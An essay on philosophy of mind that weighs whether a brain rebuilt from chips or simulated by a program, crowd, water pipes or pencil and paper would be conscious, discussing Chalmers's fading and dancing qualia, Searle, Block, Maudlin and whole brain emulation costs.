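Suppose instead that a person's neurons are replaced one by one, while the connections between them are kept. Zenon Pylyshyn discussed such a replacement in 1980. According to *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2018), the roboticist Hans Moravec thought that the person's experience wouldn't change. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked why anyone should think that a simulated brain was lying when it claimed to be conscious. But a system can make a false claim without lying, so Minsky's question doesn't settle whether a simulated brain is conscious.

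Chalmers (1995) gives a more careful argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. He defends a principle of organisational invariance, on which any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. To specify a functional organisation, one lists its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the states of all the components. The description is fine-grained enough if it determines how the system would behave in any situation. Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably enough for a brain.

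The principle concerns what can happen under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers grants that a silicon copy with no experience is conceivable and argues only that it is very unlikely to be possible in our world.

In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip. Tiny sensors turn the arriving electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip calculates what the neuron would have done, and other devices produce the right electrical and chemical outputs. When the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can communicate digitally and need the converters only where they meet living tissue. If glial cells matter to the organisation, the surgeon replaces them too. The series ends with a brain consisting entirely of chips, which Chalmers calls Robot. The "fading qualia" argument then goes like this:

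1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Robot has the person's organisation but no experience.
2. A series of small replacements leads from the person to Robot, and the organisation stays the same throughout.
3. Somewhere in the series experience disappears, either suddenly or by fading.
4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, switches off a vivid experience. Nothing else we know of in the basic laws of nature is so abrupt.
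5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series is conscious, rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
6. It is very implausible that there could be such a person.
7. So Robot probably does have experiences.

Chalmers imagines Joe, a man with half his neurons replaced by chips, at a basketball game. If replacement makes experience fade, Joe sees the players' bright red shirts as dull pink. His chips do exactly what his neurons would have done, so his mouth receives the usual signals and he says that the shirts are bright red. If he is shown two similar shades of red, he correctly says which is darker, although both look the same pink to him. He complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge. Joe isn't lying, and if beliefs are functional states, he believes what he says. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe sees bright red.

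People's experience does fade in ordinary life, for example when they fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it. A drowsy person doesn't usually insist that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. Some blind people with brain damage do deny that they are blind, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

Chalmers allows that small changes could add up to a large one, and that experience could fade gradually to nothing. He objects to what people would be like halfway through.

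Some philosophers have instead defended a sudden loss. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez that the vividness of experience, H, might change over time according to this equation:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here L reflects the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values. When L is high, H can settle at a stable positive value. As L falls, this value falls smoothly to about 0.7 at L = −1/4. If L drops any further, H can settle only at zero. One more replacement could therefore end a fairly vivid experience, even though the equation has no jumps.

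Mogensen objects that there is no positive reason to think that vividness follows this equation. He also points out that H still passes through the values in between on its way to zero. During that time, however short, the person would have dull experiences but report bright ones, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

### Switching between neurons and chips

Even if the fading argument works, Robot might see blue where the person sees red. People in the middle of the series could then see various shades of purple. They would still experience every distinction they reported, so they wouldn't be badly wrong in the way that Joe is. Chalmers has a second argument, "dancing qualia", for this possibility:

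1. Suppose that Robot has the person's organisation but sees blue where the person sees red.
2. Divide the replacement into ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one stage makes a difference large enough to notice.
3. The brains before and after that stage differ in only a tenth of their parts. A surgeon could therefore install both versions of that tenth in one head, with a switch between them.
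4. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the person's experience change noticeably each time.
5. The organisation would stay the same, so the person would not judge or report that anything had changed, even while staring at a red apple.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change.
7. So Robot probably sees red too.

Chalmers's thought experiment is close to Dennett's master switch, but Dennett switches the whole brain at once. Someone could say that his switch puts a different subject in control of the body, and that this subject would remember no change. Chalmers replaces only a tenth of the brain so that the person is plausibly the same before and after.

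The argument leaves small gaps. It can't rule out a slight difference in experience, such as between two almost identical shades of red, and it doesn't apply directly to a copy that runs much faster or slower than the brain, because the two circuits wouldn't work together. Chalmers thinks it would be odd if nature allowed only these exceptions.

Özkural expects a simulated brain to have experiences with a different "texture" from ours. It wouldn't notice the change, because its memories would replay in the new texture too. This explanation works best when the whole brain changes at once. If only a tenth of the brain switches, many of the person's memories of red may still depend on living neurons, so it is less clear why they wouldn't notice a difference between the red they see now and the red they remember.

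Chalmers adds that if the material mattered independently of the organisation, our own qualia might be dancing all the time, since the molecules in our brains are constantly changing. A defender of the biological view can reply that these changes leave living neurons in place, while replacing neurons with chips does not. Chalmers considers any such line arbitrary, but whether it is arbitrary is part of the dispute.

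Chalmers sees no point in carrying out the switching experiment, since we already know that the subject would report a constant red. He thinks this report would still be hard to dispute. But the subject is certain to give the same report whether the experience stays constant or dances, so hearing it shouldn't change anyone's view of which is more likely. The argument depends entirely on how implausible it already was that someone could miss the change. Chalmers once considered dancing qualia the stronger of his two arguments, but according to Mogensen he now prefers fading qualia.

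### Searle's trapped patient

John Searle had described a different outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), which Chalmers quotes. As chips replace the patient's neurons, her conscious experience shrinks, and she realises with horror that she has lost control of her behaviour. When doctors hold up a red object, she wants to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

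Searle's patient isn't wrong about her experience, so the objection to Joe doesn't apply to her. But Chalmers asks where her new thoughts could be taking place. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if she could see normally, and that activity went with thoughts such as "nice basketball game". Searle can't place her horror in the chips either, because he doesn't think they support any thoughts.

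This reply succeeds against the story as Searle tells it. The trapped speaker in *Where Am I?* is in a similar position but has a whole separate brain, or computer, whose states have drifted away from those of the one in control. Searle's patient has no such second system, so she can't be thinking what Searle describes unless thoughts can change without any change in what the brain is doing. Searle also considers that the chips might leave her paralysed. In that case they would have failed to preserve the brain's organisation, so this would be no objection to Chalmers's principle.

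Searle could drop the claim that his patient is horrified and keep the claim that the patient's experience shrinks. The patient would then be like Joe, with faded experiences and the usual beliefs about them, and Searle would have to argue that someone could be mistaken about their own experience in this way.

### Whether Joe's judgement counts as evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the people Chalmers wants to persuade have little reason to trust what a half-silicon brain says about its experience. They already distrust Robot, whose brain is silicon, and think it feels nothing even though it says that it sees bright red. Schwitzgebel calls this the "audience problem", according to a summary by Stephen Downes. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) adds that if experience did fade, the chips would perfectly mimic whatever inputs introspection normally relies on, so he thinks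 this is exactly the sort of case in which introspection should fail.

Similarly, suppose a mechanic replaces a fuel gauge's float with a device that always sends the signal for a full tank. The gauge will still read full as the tank empties. Its excellent record with real floats is no evidence of how accurate it will be with this device.

Chalmers's best reply is that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious. If Robot has no experience, there is nobody to be mistaken, but Joe has experiences and is thinking clearly about them. All the conscious beings we know of can generally judge their own experiences accurately when they are rational and paying attention. But they all have brains made of neurons, and their experience has never varied independently of their brains' organisation, so they can't show what would happen if the organisation stayed the same and the material changed. Joe's dull experience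 also can't correct his judgement, because his chips guarantee that he will judge as he did before.

Ned Block objects to Chalmers's claim that nothing is wrong with Joe. According to Mogensen, Block thinks Joe could naturally count as impaired, because the processes he uses to examine his experience are malfunctioning. Chalmers says these processes work as well as anyone's because they have the same organisation, but the dispute is about whether organisation is all that matters here.

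Zuboff's story shows that unchanged reports can't be enough to establish unchanged experience. Suppose a surgeon leaves the neurons alone but replaces the connections between them, one at a time, with timers that deliver the right impulses at the right moments. If everything goes to plan, the person will say at every stage that the shirts are bright red. By the reasoning about Joe, the person should still see bright red when timers have replaced every connection. Chalmers can answer that this person stops being rational along the way, since an unexpected question would get no sensible response. That seems right, but it means that the argument depends on the processes behind the reports working properly, and Block and Chalmers disagree about what that requires.

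The critics also have to explain why our own judgements about experience are right. Those judgements come from the activity of our neurons, and chips could produce the same judgements without the experience, so it may seem a lucky coincidence that ours are correct. The best answer is probably that the experience is the neural activity, so that in us the experience causes the report, while in Robot something else does. This position is coherent, and a person who holds it can still trust her own introspection, but she has to accept that there could be people like Joe.

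Schwitzgebel objects that the replacement argument doesn't establish that a brain made of other materials would be conscious. He doesn't claim that only beings with neurons can be conscious, and he thinks it would be suspicious if, among many intelligent species across the universe, humans alone had experiences.

### Fading without faded experience

Mogensen tries to resist the argument without saying that Joe is wrong about his experience. Suppose that seeing the game is a particular pattern of activity that has to occur in a brain, just as water has to be H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is in a brain. Mogensen compares this to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue, but at no point does it become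 a bronze statue of someone else.

On this view, Joe has either the original bright red experience or none, rather than a dull pink one, and there is no definite answer as to which. As more neurons are replaced, it becomes less and less true that he sees bright red, until it is false. No single replacement definitely takes a person from vivid experience to none, and nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about what he experiences.

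Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries, though we can't know where they are. They would have to say that a single replacement ends the experience. Mogensen also answers them, by imagining someone who writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing the pencil more lightly each time. The writing grows fainter, but it still describes bright yellow socks until there is no sentence left. An experience might likewise represent bright red until the brain activity carrying it no longer counts as brain activity.

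Many philosophers, including Searle and Chalmers, doubt that it can be indefinite whether someone is conscious. They think that however faint an experience is, either there is something it is like to have it or there isn't. Mogensen replies that consciousness presumably evolved through many small changes, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life is hard to believe. He also says that assuming a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question, since anyone who thinks consciousness is a form of brain activity should expect it to be as vague as "brain activity" is.

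A bigger difficulty arises if the surgeon replaces all the neurons for vision first. Joe's neurons for hearing and smell are still there, so it seems he should hear the crowd and smell the food but see nothing. He would then be blind without noticing. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that each part of the brain's activity is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious whole. Replacing the visual neurons then makes it less clear whether the whole pattern is brain activity, which puts Joe's hearing in doubt as well as his sight.

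Surprisingly, this implies that chips at the back of the brain could make it indefinite whether a person hears anything, even though all his neurons for hearing are intact and working normally. Mogensen acknowledges that the assumption is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a similar view about the unity of experience. A philosopher who thinks that local activity in the visual areas is enough for seeing might reject the assumption. Such activity might not always be available for report, so she already has reason to doubt that healthy people can always tell what they experience.

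Mogensen's response shows that the biological view is consistent with the replacement story, but gives no independent reason to think that consciousness has to be brain activity. Schwitzgebel's objection is simpler and probably stronger, because it requires no particular theory of vagueness or of the unity of experience. Chalmers's argument still shows what someone must accept to deny that Robot is conscious, but a determined opponent can accept those consequences.

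### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

These objections all grant that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Schwitzgebel reports that Rosa Cao (*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, 2022), Block and Godfrey-Smith have argued that this is probably impossible. They argue that nothing could reproduce the many small-scale mechanisms neurons depend on without reproducing much of the chemistry.

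Schwitzgebel gives the example of nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons release and that passes through cell membranes to affect nearby cells without using a synapse. A chip that copied only the signals at a neuron's synapses would deprive its neighbours of the gas. Engineers could add a tiny gas supply and a detector, but they would have to do the same for every other substance that affects how neurons work, and an artificial neuron that did all this might end up being a cell.

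Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection. His principle is that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. If no silicon system can have a brain's organisation, the principle is still true, but it doesn't apply to silicon. This reply saves the principle but makes it much less useful, because people are interested in the argument mainly to find out whether something very unlike a brain could be conscious. The principle can't be used to answer that question if nothing very unlike a brain can share its organisation.

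The fading argument needs the chips to keep Joe's behaviour normal, even though a brain in a vat needn't match its embodied twin exactly to have a mind. If the chips changed what Joe says and does, his experience could become duller while his reports became duller too, and he wouldn't be making any mistake. Godfrey-Smith's worry that small timing errors would add up raises the same problem. The chips would have to keep their errors within the variation that real neurons show anyway. Whether they could is an empirical question, and nitric oxide alone doesn't settle it.

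### From a chip to a program

A brain made entirely of chips is still very different from a computer simulating a brain. The chip brain has a separate device for each original neuron, and each device acts directly on the ones connected to it. In an ordinary simulation, a neuron is a set of stored numbers, and a processor updates one neuron's numbers before moving on to the next. One simulated neuron affects another only through this shared hardware. A person could therefore accept that the chip brain is conscious but doubt that the program has the same organisation.

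Cao's chemical objection is less of a problem for the program. A chip next to a living cell has to give it real nitric oxide, but a whole-brain program needs only a number for the gas's concentration, since its simulated cells respond to numbers. So the objection doesn't show that the program must leave out something that affects what the brain does. But if no chip can take a neuron's place in a living brain, there is no series of people with partly replaced brains leading to the program, and the fading argument can't be used to defend it.

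If such chips are possible, the series could continue all the way to a program. Each device in the skull could be a simple radio relay, with a distant computer doing the neuron's calculations. As the surgeon replaced more neurons, the computer would simulate more of the brain, until it simulated all of it and the relays only connected it to the eyes and muscles. Joe would keep describing bright red shirts. A critic would most likely object at the point where one processor starts working through all the neurons in turn. Chalmers thinks that even this need not destroy the organisation. He imagines tiny people who take over the neurons' jobs and then gradually combine them, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does them all.

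## A brain simulated by people, water pipes or pencil and paper

Dneprov (1961) imagined people doing the jobs of a machine's parts before Chalmers did. In *The Game*, a Soviet science-fiction story, 1,400 young mathematicians spend hours in a stadium passing binary numbers to one another. Each follows a few simple rules about what to do with a number and whom to give it to, and none of them knows what it is for. The next day Professor Zarubin explains that they were acting as the switches and memory cells of a Ural, a Soviet computer, and that together they translated a sentence into Russian from Portuguese, a language none of them knows. The last word came out as gibberish, apparently because a student had left early.

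Zarubin concludes that machines can't think. One of the mathematicians, Golovin, objects that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that many neurons produce a thought together. Zarubin asks whether the air in the stadium was full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to the people there, and Golovin sits down. He gives up too easily, because Zarubin has only made the idea sound silly. Golovin could also have pointed out that the Ural was just looking up words and applying rules of grammar. Computational functionalists can agree that this isn't the right computation for a mind.

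A crowd that imitated a brain would be harder to dismiss. In 1974 Lawrence Davis imagined duplicating a brain with telephone lines and offices full of people. The best-known version of this thought experiment appeared in 1978.

### The population of China

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block first imagines a body that looks human from the outside but has a crowd of tiny men in its head. A card on the wall shows a letter for the system's current state, and lights show which signals are arriving from the senses. Each man watches for one combination of letter and lights. When the card shows G and light 17 comes on, for example, one man presses button 191 to send a signal towards the muscles, then changes the card to M. Together the men carry out a complete table of rules that describes you, the kind of table Putnam had in mind.

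Block then gives these jobs to the people of China, about a billion of them at the time. They communicate by two-way radio with one another and with an artificial body, and satellites display the current letter for everyone to see. For an hour the system does what you would do. An hour is enough because, during that time, the crowd would have responded as you would to any other input. If following the table is enough for a mind, then pinching the artificial arm causes a pain that none of the billion people feels. Block thinks we have good reason to doubt this.

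Block's citizens each carry out one line of a table whose states are states of the whole person, so nothing in the system corresponds to a neuron. Philosophers often retell the story with each person playing one neuron, which is a different case. Block's version would take far more than a billion people. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that an adequate system would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 people. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Tables grow this fast because they need separate lines for every state of the whole system, and each extra on–off switch doubles the number of states. A hundred million switches have more combined settings than the Churchlands' figure.

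A crowd with one person per neuron would need about 86 billion people, roughly ten times the world's population. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* discusses such a crowd and concedes that China's population is too small, and that the citizens would be too slow and would get bored. But the case still seems intelligible, and if such a crowd would have no mental states like ours, almost every variety of functionalism is false.

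The neuron version is the relevant one for simulated brains. Block suggests that we doubt that his own crowd has a mind partly because it lacks our neurophysiology and perhaps our psychology, and it isn't unreasonable to think that a mind like ours depends on them. A crowd playing neurons would share much more of the brain's inner organisation, so Block's explanation gives less reason to doubt that it has a mind.

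He also argues that, for both crowds, the best explanation for the artificial body's screams is that someone designed the system to mimic yours, so the screams are poor evidence of pain. This seems right, and it also applies to a simulated brain that says its finger hurts. But the argument only removes a reason to believe there is pain, and gives no reason to think there is none.

### The man and the water pipes

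In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with an English rule book for handling Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the characters by shape, and sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

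Some researchers at Berkeley and MIT replied that the program could simulate the firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. If a machine running that program didn't understand Chinese, they asked, how could the speaker? Searle calls this the "brain simulator reply". He answers it by imagining that the man operates a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and after the right "firings" the pipes produce an answer in Chinese. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy only the sequence of firings and leave out the causal properties that let a brain produce thoughts. He later compared this to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet.

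The natural response is Golovin's. No single neuron in the speaker's brain understands Chinese, so we should ask whether the man and the pipes understand it together. This response is stronger here than in the original room because the pipes have a part for each synapse, and the man only opens each valve when the rules require it. In the brain, chemistry does that job without understanding Chinese.

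Searle finds it absurd that a man and some pipes could jointly understand anything. He also argues that the man could memorise the layout of the pipes and carry out all the firings in his imagination. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that nothing in the system would.

But something inside a person can have a property that the person lacks. For example, the hemisphere that surgeons isolate in a hemispherotomy may have experiences that the talking patient knows nothing about. If Searle's principle were right, neuroscientists could find out whether it does by asking the patient.

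In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) makes a similar objection using the example of a toothache. If running a certain program were enough to produce a toothache, a man who ran it by hand still wouldn't expect his own tooth to hurt. The toothache would belong to a separate subject that he had created by running the program. Likewise, we should expect the man in Searle's thought experiment not to understand Chinese, whether or not the system does.

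Searle complains that this begs the question, because the only reason to believe in a second subject is that the right answers come out. A stomach also has inputs and outputs, he says, and at some level of description it runs programs too, but it understands nothing. That is a reasonable complaint about the original room. With the pipes there is a further reason, which is that they go through the same pattern of activity as a brain that does understand Chinese, and a stomach doesn't. Searle thinks the pattern is only a "formal shadow" of what matters. He may be right, but the story of the man and the pipes doesn't show it. He needs a separate argument that the brain's chemistry, or something equivalent to it, does work that the pattern can't do. (His later claim that computation exists only relative to an observer would be one such argument.)

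### Pencil and paper

The simulation can do without pipes too. A program is a long list of simple steps, so a woman with a pencil, a rule book and enough paper could carry it out by hand. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If she updated one synapse every second and never slept, a single pass through the brain would take:

10¹⁴ seconds ÷ 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds per year ≈ 3 million years

If each pass moved the simulated brain forward by a thousandth of a second, simulating one second would take her about 3 billion years. If she had started at the Big Bang, she would by now have simulated between four and five seconds, perhaps enough for the simulated person to notice a burnt finger and pull it away. At fifty numbers to a sheet, the paper for each pass would stack more than halfway to the Moon. If all 8 billion people shared the work, a pass would take three and a half hours, and a simulated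 second would take nearly five months.

These figures show how little we can trust our picture of the simulation, though they don't show that it would lack a mind. We picture a woman at a desk with a few sheets of paper, and nothing on the desk seems to be in pain. That scene would be a tiny part of the process, like a single chemical reaction at a single synapse.

A better objection is that numbers on paper don't do anything to one another. A signal in a neuron makes the next neuron fire, but a written 7 has no effect until the woman reads it. As long as she follows the rules, though, what she writes depends on what she reads. If someone altered a number overnight, the rest of her calculation would come out differently. The finished pile of paper wouldn't respond to anything, so it is more like the film of the thermostat. If anything here has a mind, then, it is the process of calculating,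 and the claim that a pile of paper can't feel pain is irrelevant.

### Maudlin's two machines

Maudlin has no sympathy for arguments that rely on how odd the materials sound. He finds it incomprehensible that pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, but equally incomprehensible that impulses in neurons do. His own argument uses clockwork and troughs of water, but it doesn't depend on their being the wrong stuff. He argues that these three claims can't all be true:

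1. There is a program such that any machine running it on certain data has, say, a toothache while it runs.
2. Nothing has a toothache unless it is carrying out a non-trivial computation.
3. Whether a system has a toothache at a given time depends only on the physical activity in it at that time. An idle object that doesn't affect anything can't make the difference.

The first machine, Klara, is a clockwork computer that runs the toothache program. Its memory is a row of troughs, each standing for 1 when full of water and 0 when empty. Maudlin works out which trough Klara visits at each step of one particular run, and rearranges the troughs so that it will visit them in order from left to right. Where Klara returns to a trough, he adds a second trough to the row and joins the two with a pipe.

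The second machine, Olympia, does the same thing much more simply. An arm with a hose moves along the row and fills or drains exactly the troughs that Klara would have filled or drained. The arm alone doesn't compute anything of interest, since it would do the same whatever was in the troughs. So Maudlin places a copy of Klara at every trough. A block of wood between the copy's gears freezes it in the state Klara would have reached at that step, and a chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If the water isn't at the expected level when the arm arrives, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. That copy then takes over, and the arm stops.

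Olympia would now respond to any change the way Klara would, so she is running the same program. By claim 1, she therefore has a toothache. But if the troughs start as they did for Klara's run, no float moves, and every copy of Klara stands still throughout.

Maudlin then hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without letting it touch them. If a chain pulled out a wooden block now, the gears would jam against the metal. Olympia can no longer respond to changes, so she isn't running the program, and by claim 2 she has no toothache. But her movements on this run are exactly the same as before. By claim 3, the metal can't have removed a toothache, so at least one of the claims is false.

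A computational functionalist could give up claim 3 and say that experience depends on what a system would have done as well as on what it does. Whether a watchman is guarding a building on a quiet night depends in this way on whether he would raise the alarm or run away, even if he only sits in a chair. But whether someone has a toothache doesn't seem to depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Maudlin imagines two recordings that show the same neurons in a person's brain firing in the same order on two occasions. Between the two occasions, someone cut a connection that played no part in either. He thinks the computational functionalist would have to allow that the person may have been conscious only on the first occasion, which is very hard to believe.

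Others have tried to keep the computational view by changing what counts as computing. Klein (2008) argues that a system can carry out a program for some inputs without having the machinery for all of them. Whether it does so on a given run depends only on how its active parts change. On this account the pieces of metal shouldn't matter, though Klein then has to explain why the arm alone doesn't count as running the program. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations.

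The most attractive response is close to Maudlin's own conclusion, which is that a functionalist should care about what causes what during the run. In Klara, each step helps to bring about the next, whereas in Olympia the arm fills one trough after another, and what it does at one doesn't affect what it does at the next. A functionalist can therefore say that Olympia has no toothache, with or without the metal. The neurons that fired on a schedule in Zuboff's story lacked the brain's counterfactual structure. Olympia has that structure, but only because of machinery that does nothing, so having the structure probably isn't enough for a mind. Maudlin leaves open whether a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious if its parts acted on one another as neurons do.

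### What makes these cases seem mindless

The thought experiments in which a crowd, water pipes or pencil and paper simulate a brain are persuasive mostly because we feel that nothing in them could have a mind. We should find out which features of the cases prompt this feeling before we treat it as evidence.

Slowness may add to the impression that these simulations have no mind, but it isn't the main cause. Block's tiny men could work at normal speed, and the system they run would seem no more conscious. He also imagines creatures so slow that we could talk to them only with time-lapse photography, and they would need slowed-down films of us. It would be strange to deny that they have minds just because they are slow.

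Perhaps a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as its working parts. Putnam once proposed a rule of this kind for pain, to exclude swarms of bees. Block answers with a story about tiny aliens who build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them so that they behave just as the particles do. You settle in that part of the universe, eat the local food, and after some years are made mostly of spaceships. Your neurons still work normally, and Block thinks you would still feel pain. The rule also can't explain our reaction to a clockwork machine, which contains no agents.

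Barnett (2008), in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, begins with a much simpler case, a pair of people. We can ask what it was like to be Descartes, or to be Thomas Hobbes, but it seems absurd to ask what it was like to be the pair of them, because a pair of people can't feel anything beyond what each of them feels. Yet a pair isn't slow or large, and it isn't simulating anything. This sense of absurdity can therefore arise without any simulation, so it gives little support to the idea that a system lacks a mind because it is a simulation.

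Barnett then changes the pair to see whether it still seems absurd that a pair could feel anything. The whole population of the world seems no better a candidate than two people. A pair of carrots or a pair of neurons seems just as incapable of feeling sick. Next he imagines shrinking Descartes and Hobbes and training them to replace the two halves of the mathematician Pierre de Fermat's brain. When someone pinches Fermat's arm, the two philosophers exchange signals and Fermat's mouth says "Stop that!" It still seems absurd that the pair feels the pinch.

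Finally, Barnett imagines looking at an ordinary living person through magic goggles. The first pair shows the separate cells of the skin, and the strongest shows particles with vast gaps between them. Seen this way, he says, the person's body seems no more capable of experience than a galaxy. He concludes that our everyday idea of a conscious being requires it to be simple, meaning that it has no parts. A brain usually seems capable of experience because we think of it as a single lump.

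Barnett relies on his own reactions, which not everyone shares. Dennett, for example, thinks the population of China could have a mind. The goggles also hide the face and behaviour that normally lead us to think someone is conscious, which might explain why the particles seem lifeless. But that wouldn't explain the case of Fermat, whose face and voice are as lively as ever. Barnett's explanation fits more cases than any other, and it is at least a large part of the truth.

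He doesn't claim that conscious beings really are simple. If they are, no brain is conscious, and a person's experiences must belong to something else, such as a soul. If they aren't, the feeling is wrong about brains, and we shouldn't rely on it to judge whether crowds or pipes could be conscious. So a person who believes that the brain itself is conscious can't use the feeling as evidence that a simulated brain isn't.

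Block anticipates part of this. He admits that "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" seems no better suited to having experiences than a crowd of little men. But he says we can ignore our doubts about brains because we know that we have both brains and experiences, and we know nothing like that about crowds. Barnett replies that Block is assuming that we are things with parts, but most people in this debate share that assumption. Block's point is a good reason not to be confident that the crowd feels anything. But it falls well short of showing that the crowd feels nothing, because it would apply equally to any kind of system whose experiences we have never had, including intelligent aliens.

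## A brain simulated particle by particle

Searle's water pipes have one connection for each synapse, but a brain contains much more than synapses. Hormones, electric fields and glial cells all affect what neurons do, and any of them might matter to a mind. The next simulation avoids this objection. Like the machine in the opening example, it models only particles and has no variables for neurons.

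### How the program works

Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, point out that the stored values in a brain simulation could stand for thoughts, neurons or atoms. Here they stand for atoms, so each entry gives an atom's type, its position and its velocity. For every step forward in time, the computer does the following:

1. It calculates the force on each atom from the positions of the atoms around it.
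2. It updates the atom's velocity: new velocity = old velocity + (force ÷ mass) × time step.
3. It updates the atom's position: new position = old position + new velocity × time step.
4. It stores the new values and starts again.

The time step has to be short compared with the fastest process in the brain. A hydrogen atom in a water molecule vibrates about once every ten femtoseconds, and a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Chemists who simulate molecules therefore use steps of about one femtosecond, so simulating one second of the person's life takes about 10¹⁵ steps.

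The forces in the first line are approximate. Real forces between atoms depend on their electrons, which obey quantum mechanics, and chemists usually replace the quantum calculation with simpler formulas. The simplest ones treat the bonds between atoms as springs that never break. With those formulas, sodium ions could flow into a neuron through its channels, but the neuron couldn't break down ATP to power the pumps that push the sodium back out. The simulated brain would soon stop working, so the program needs formulas that let bonds break and form.

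No single item in the computer's memory represents a neuron or a thought. A biologist could still find the neurons by searching the stored particle positions for closed membranes made of a thin double layer of fatty molecules. She could then calculate the voltage across each membrane from the charges on either side. When a neuron fires, the forces on sodium ions drive them into the cell, which raises the voltage, even though the program has no rule for firing.

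The same is true of larger patterns such as the brain's rhythms, as Sandberg and Bostrom explain in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. If these rhythms result from how the brain's small parts behave, a program that simulates all those parts correctly will produce the rhythms too, whether or not the programmers understand them. The programmers need to know a lot of physics and chemistry and the starting position of every atom, but they don't need a theory of memory or pain.

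Block argued that a crowd's screams were poor evidence of pain because someone had designed the system to mimic a person. This argument is a little weaker here, because the programmers specified only how atoms attract and repel one another, and nothing about screaming. But they copied the starting positions from a brain that would scream, so the screams are still weak evidence on their own. To explain them, though, we would have to describe a signal arriving from a burnt finger and spreading through the simulated cortex, as in a living person.

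### What the extra detail achieves

Some critics of brain simulation reject the "neuron doctrine", the idea that the firing of neurons is enough to explain thought and consciousness. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) distinguish several versions of this criticism in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*. It may mean that the brain's chemistry matters in itself, that the brain's processes are essentially continuous, or that what the brain does is too complex for a digital computer. It may also mean only that programmers have been simulating the wrong things, which is not an objection to simulation itself.

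Plenty of evidence supports the last of these readings. Sandberg and Bostrom describe waves of calcium that spread through networks of glial cells and excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Nitric oxide can travel a tenth of a millimetre or more from the cell that released it. In some places the current from one neuron's firing also flows through its neighbours and changes how easily they fire.

Programmers could add other features of the brain, such as its electric fields and the detailed activity of its glia, to a neuron-level simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom imagine simulating the electric fields by dividing the brain into about 1.4 × 10¹² small blocks, which would take only about 10 terabytes of memory. They expect detailed glial activity to take at least ten times as much memory as the neurons. But programmers can add only what they know about. In 2008, researchers knew of more than 200 substances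 that modify the activity of neurons, and by one estimate they would find around 50 more transmitters.

A particle-level program would automatically include an undiscovered transmitter, since the transmitter is made of atoms. Anaesthetic molecules added to the simulated blood would attach to the simulated proteins and quieten the brain, even if nobody knew how the drug worked. Dennett's technicians, by contrast, would have had to work out what codeine does to a brain and write its effects into Hubert.

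A particle-by-particle simulation includes glial cells and electric fields, so critics can no longer deny it a mind on the grounds that it leaves them out. Critics who object that simulated sodium isn't sodium can keep their objection, since no further detail will answer it. A dualist who thinks a soul affects the brain would expect a program that follows only the atoms to start behaving differently from a person.

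The program leaves out everything beyond the brain, so the simulated brain needs another source of blood, hormones and nerve signals. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the body's chemistry to be fairly simple to simulate by comparison. It involves perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, whose levels mostly change over a second or more.

### What one simulated second would cost

A rough calculation shows how much work this would take. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and is mostly water, so we can count its atoms as if it were all water:

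1,400 g ÷ 18 g per mole ≈ 78 moles ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁵ molecules

4.7 × 10²⁵ molecules × 3 atoms ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms

Suppose that the computer needs 1,000 operations to update one atom once. Then one simulated second takes:

1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms × 10¹⁵ steps × 1,000 operations ≈ 10⁴⁴ operations

The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, based on an efficient method. If the program calculated the force between every pair of atoms, it would need about 10²⁶ calculations per atom at every step. Chemists avoid this by treating distant atoms in groups.

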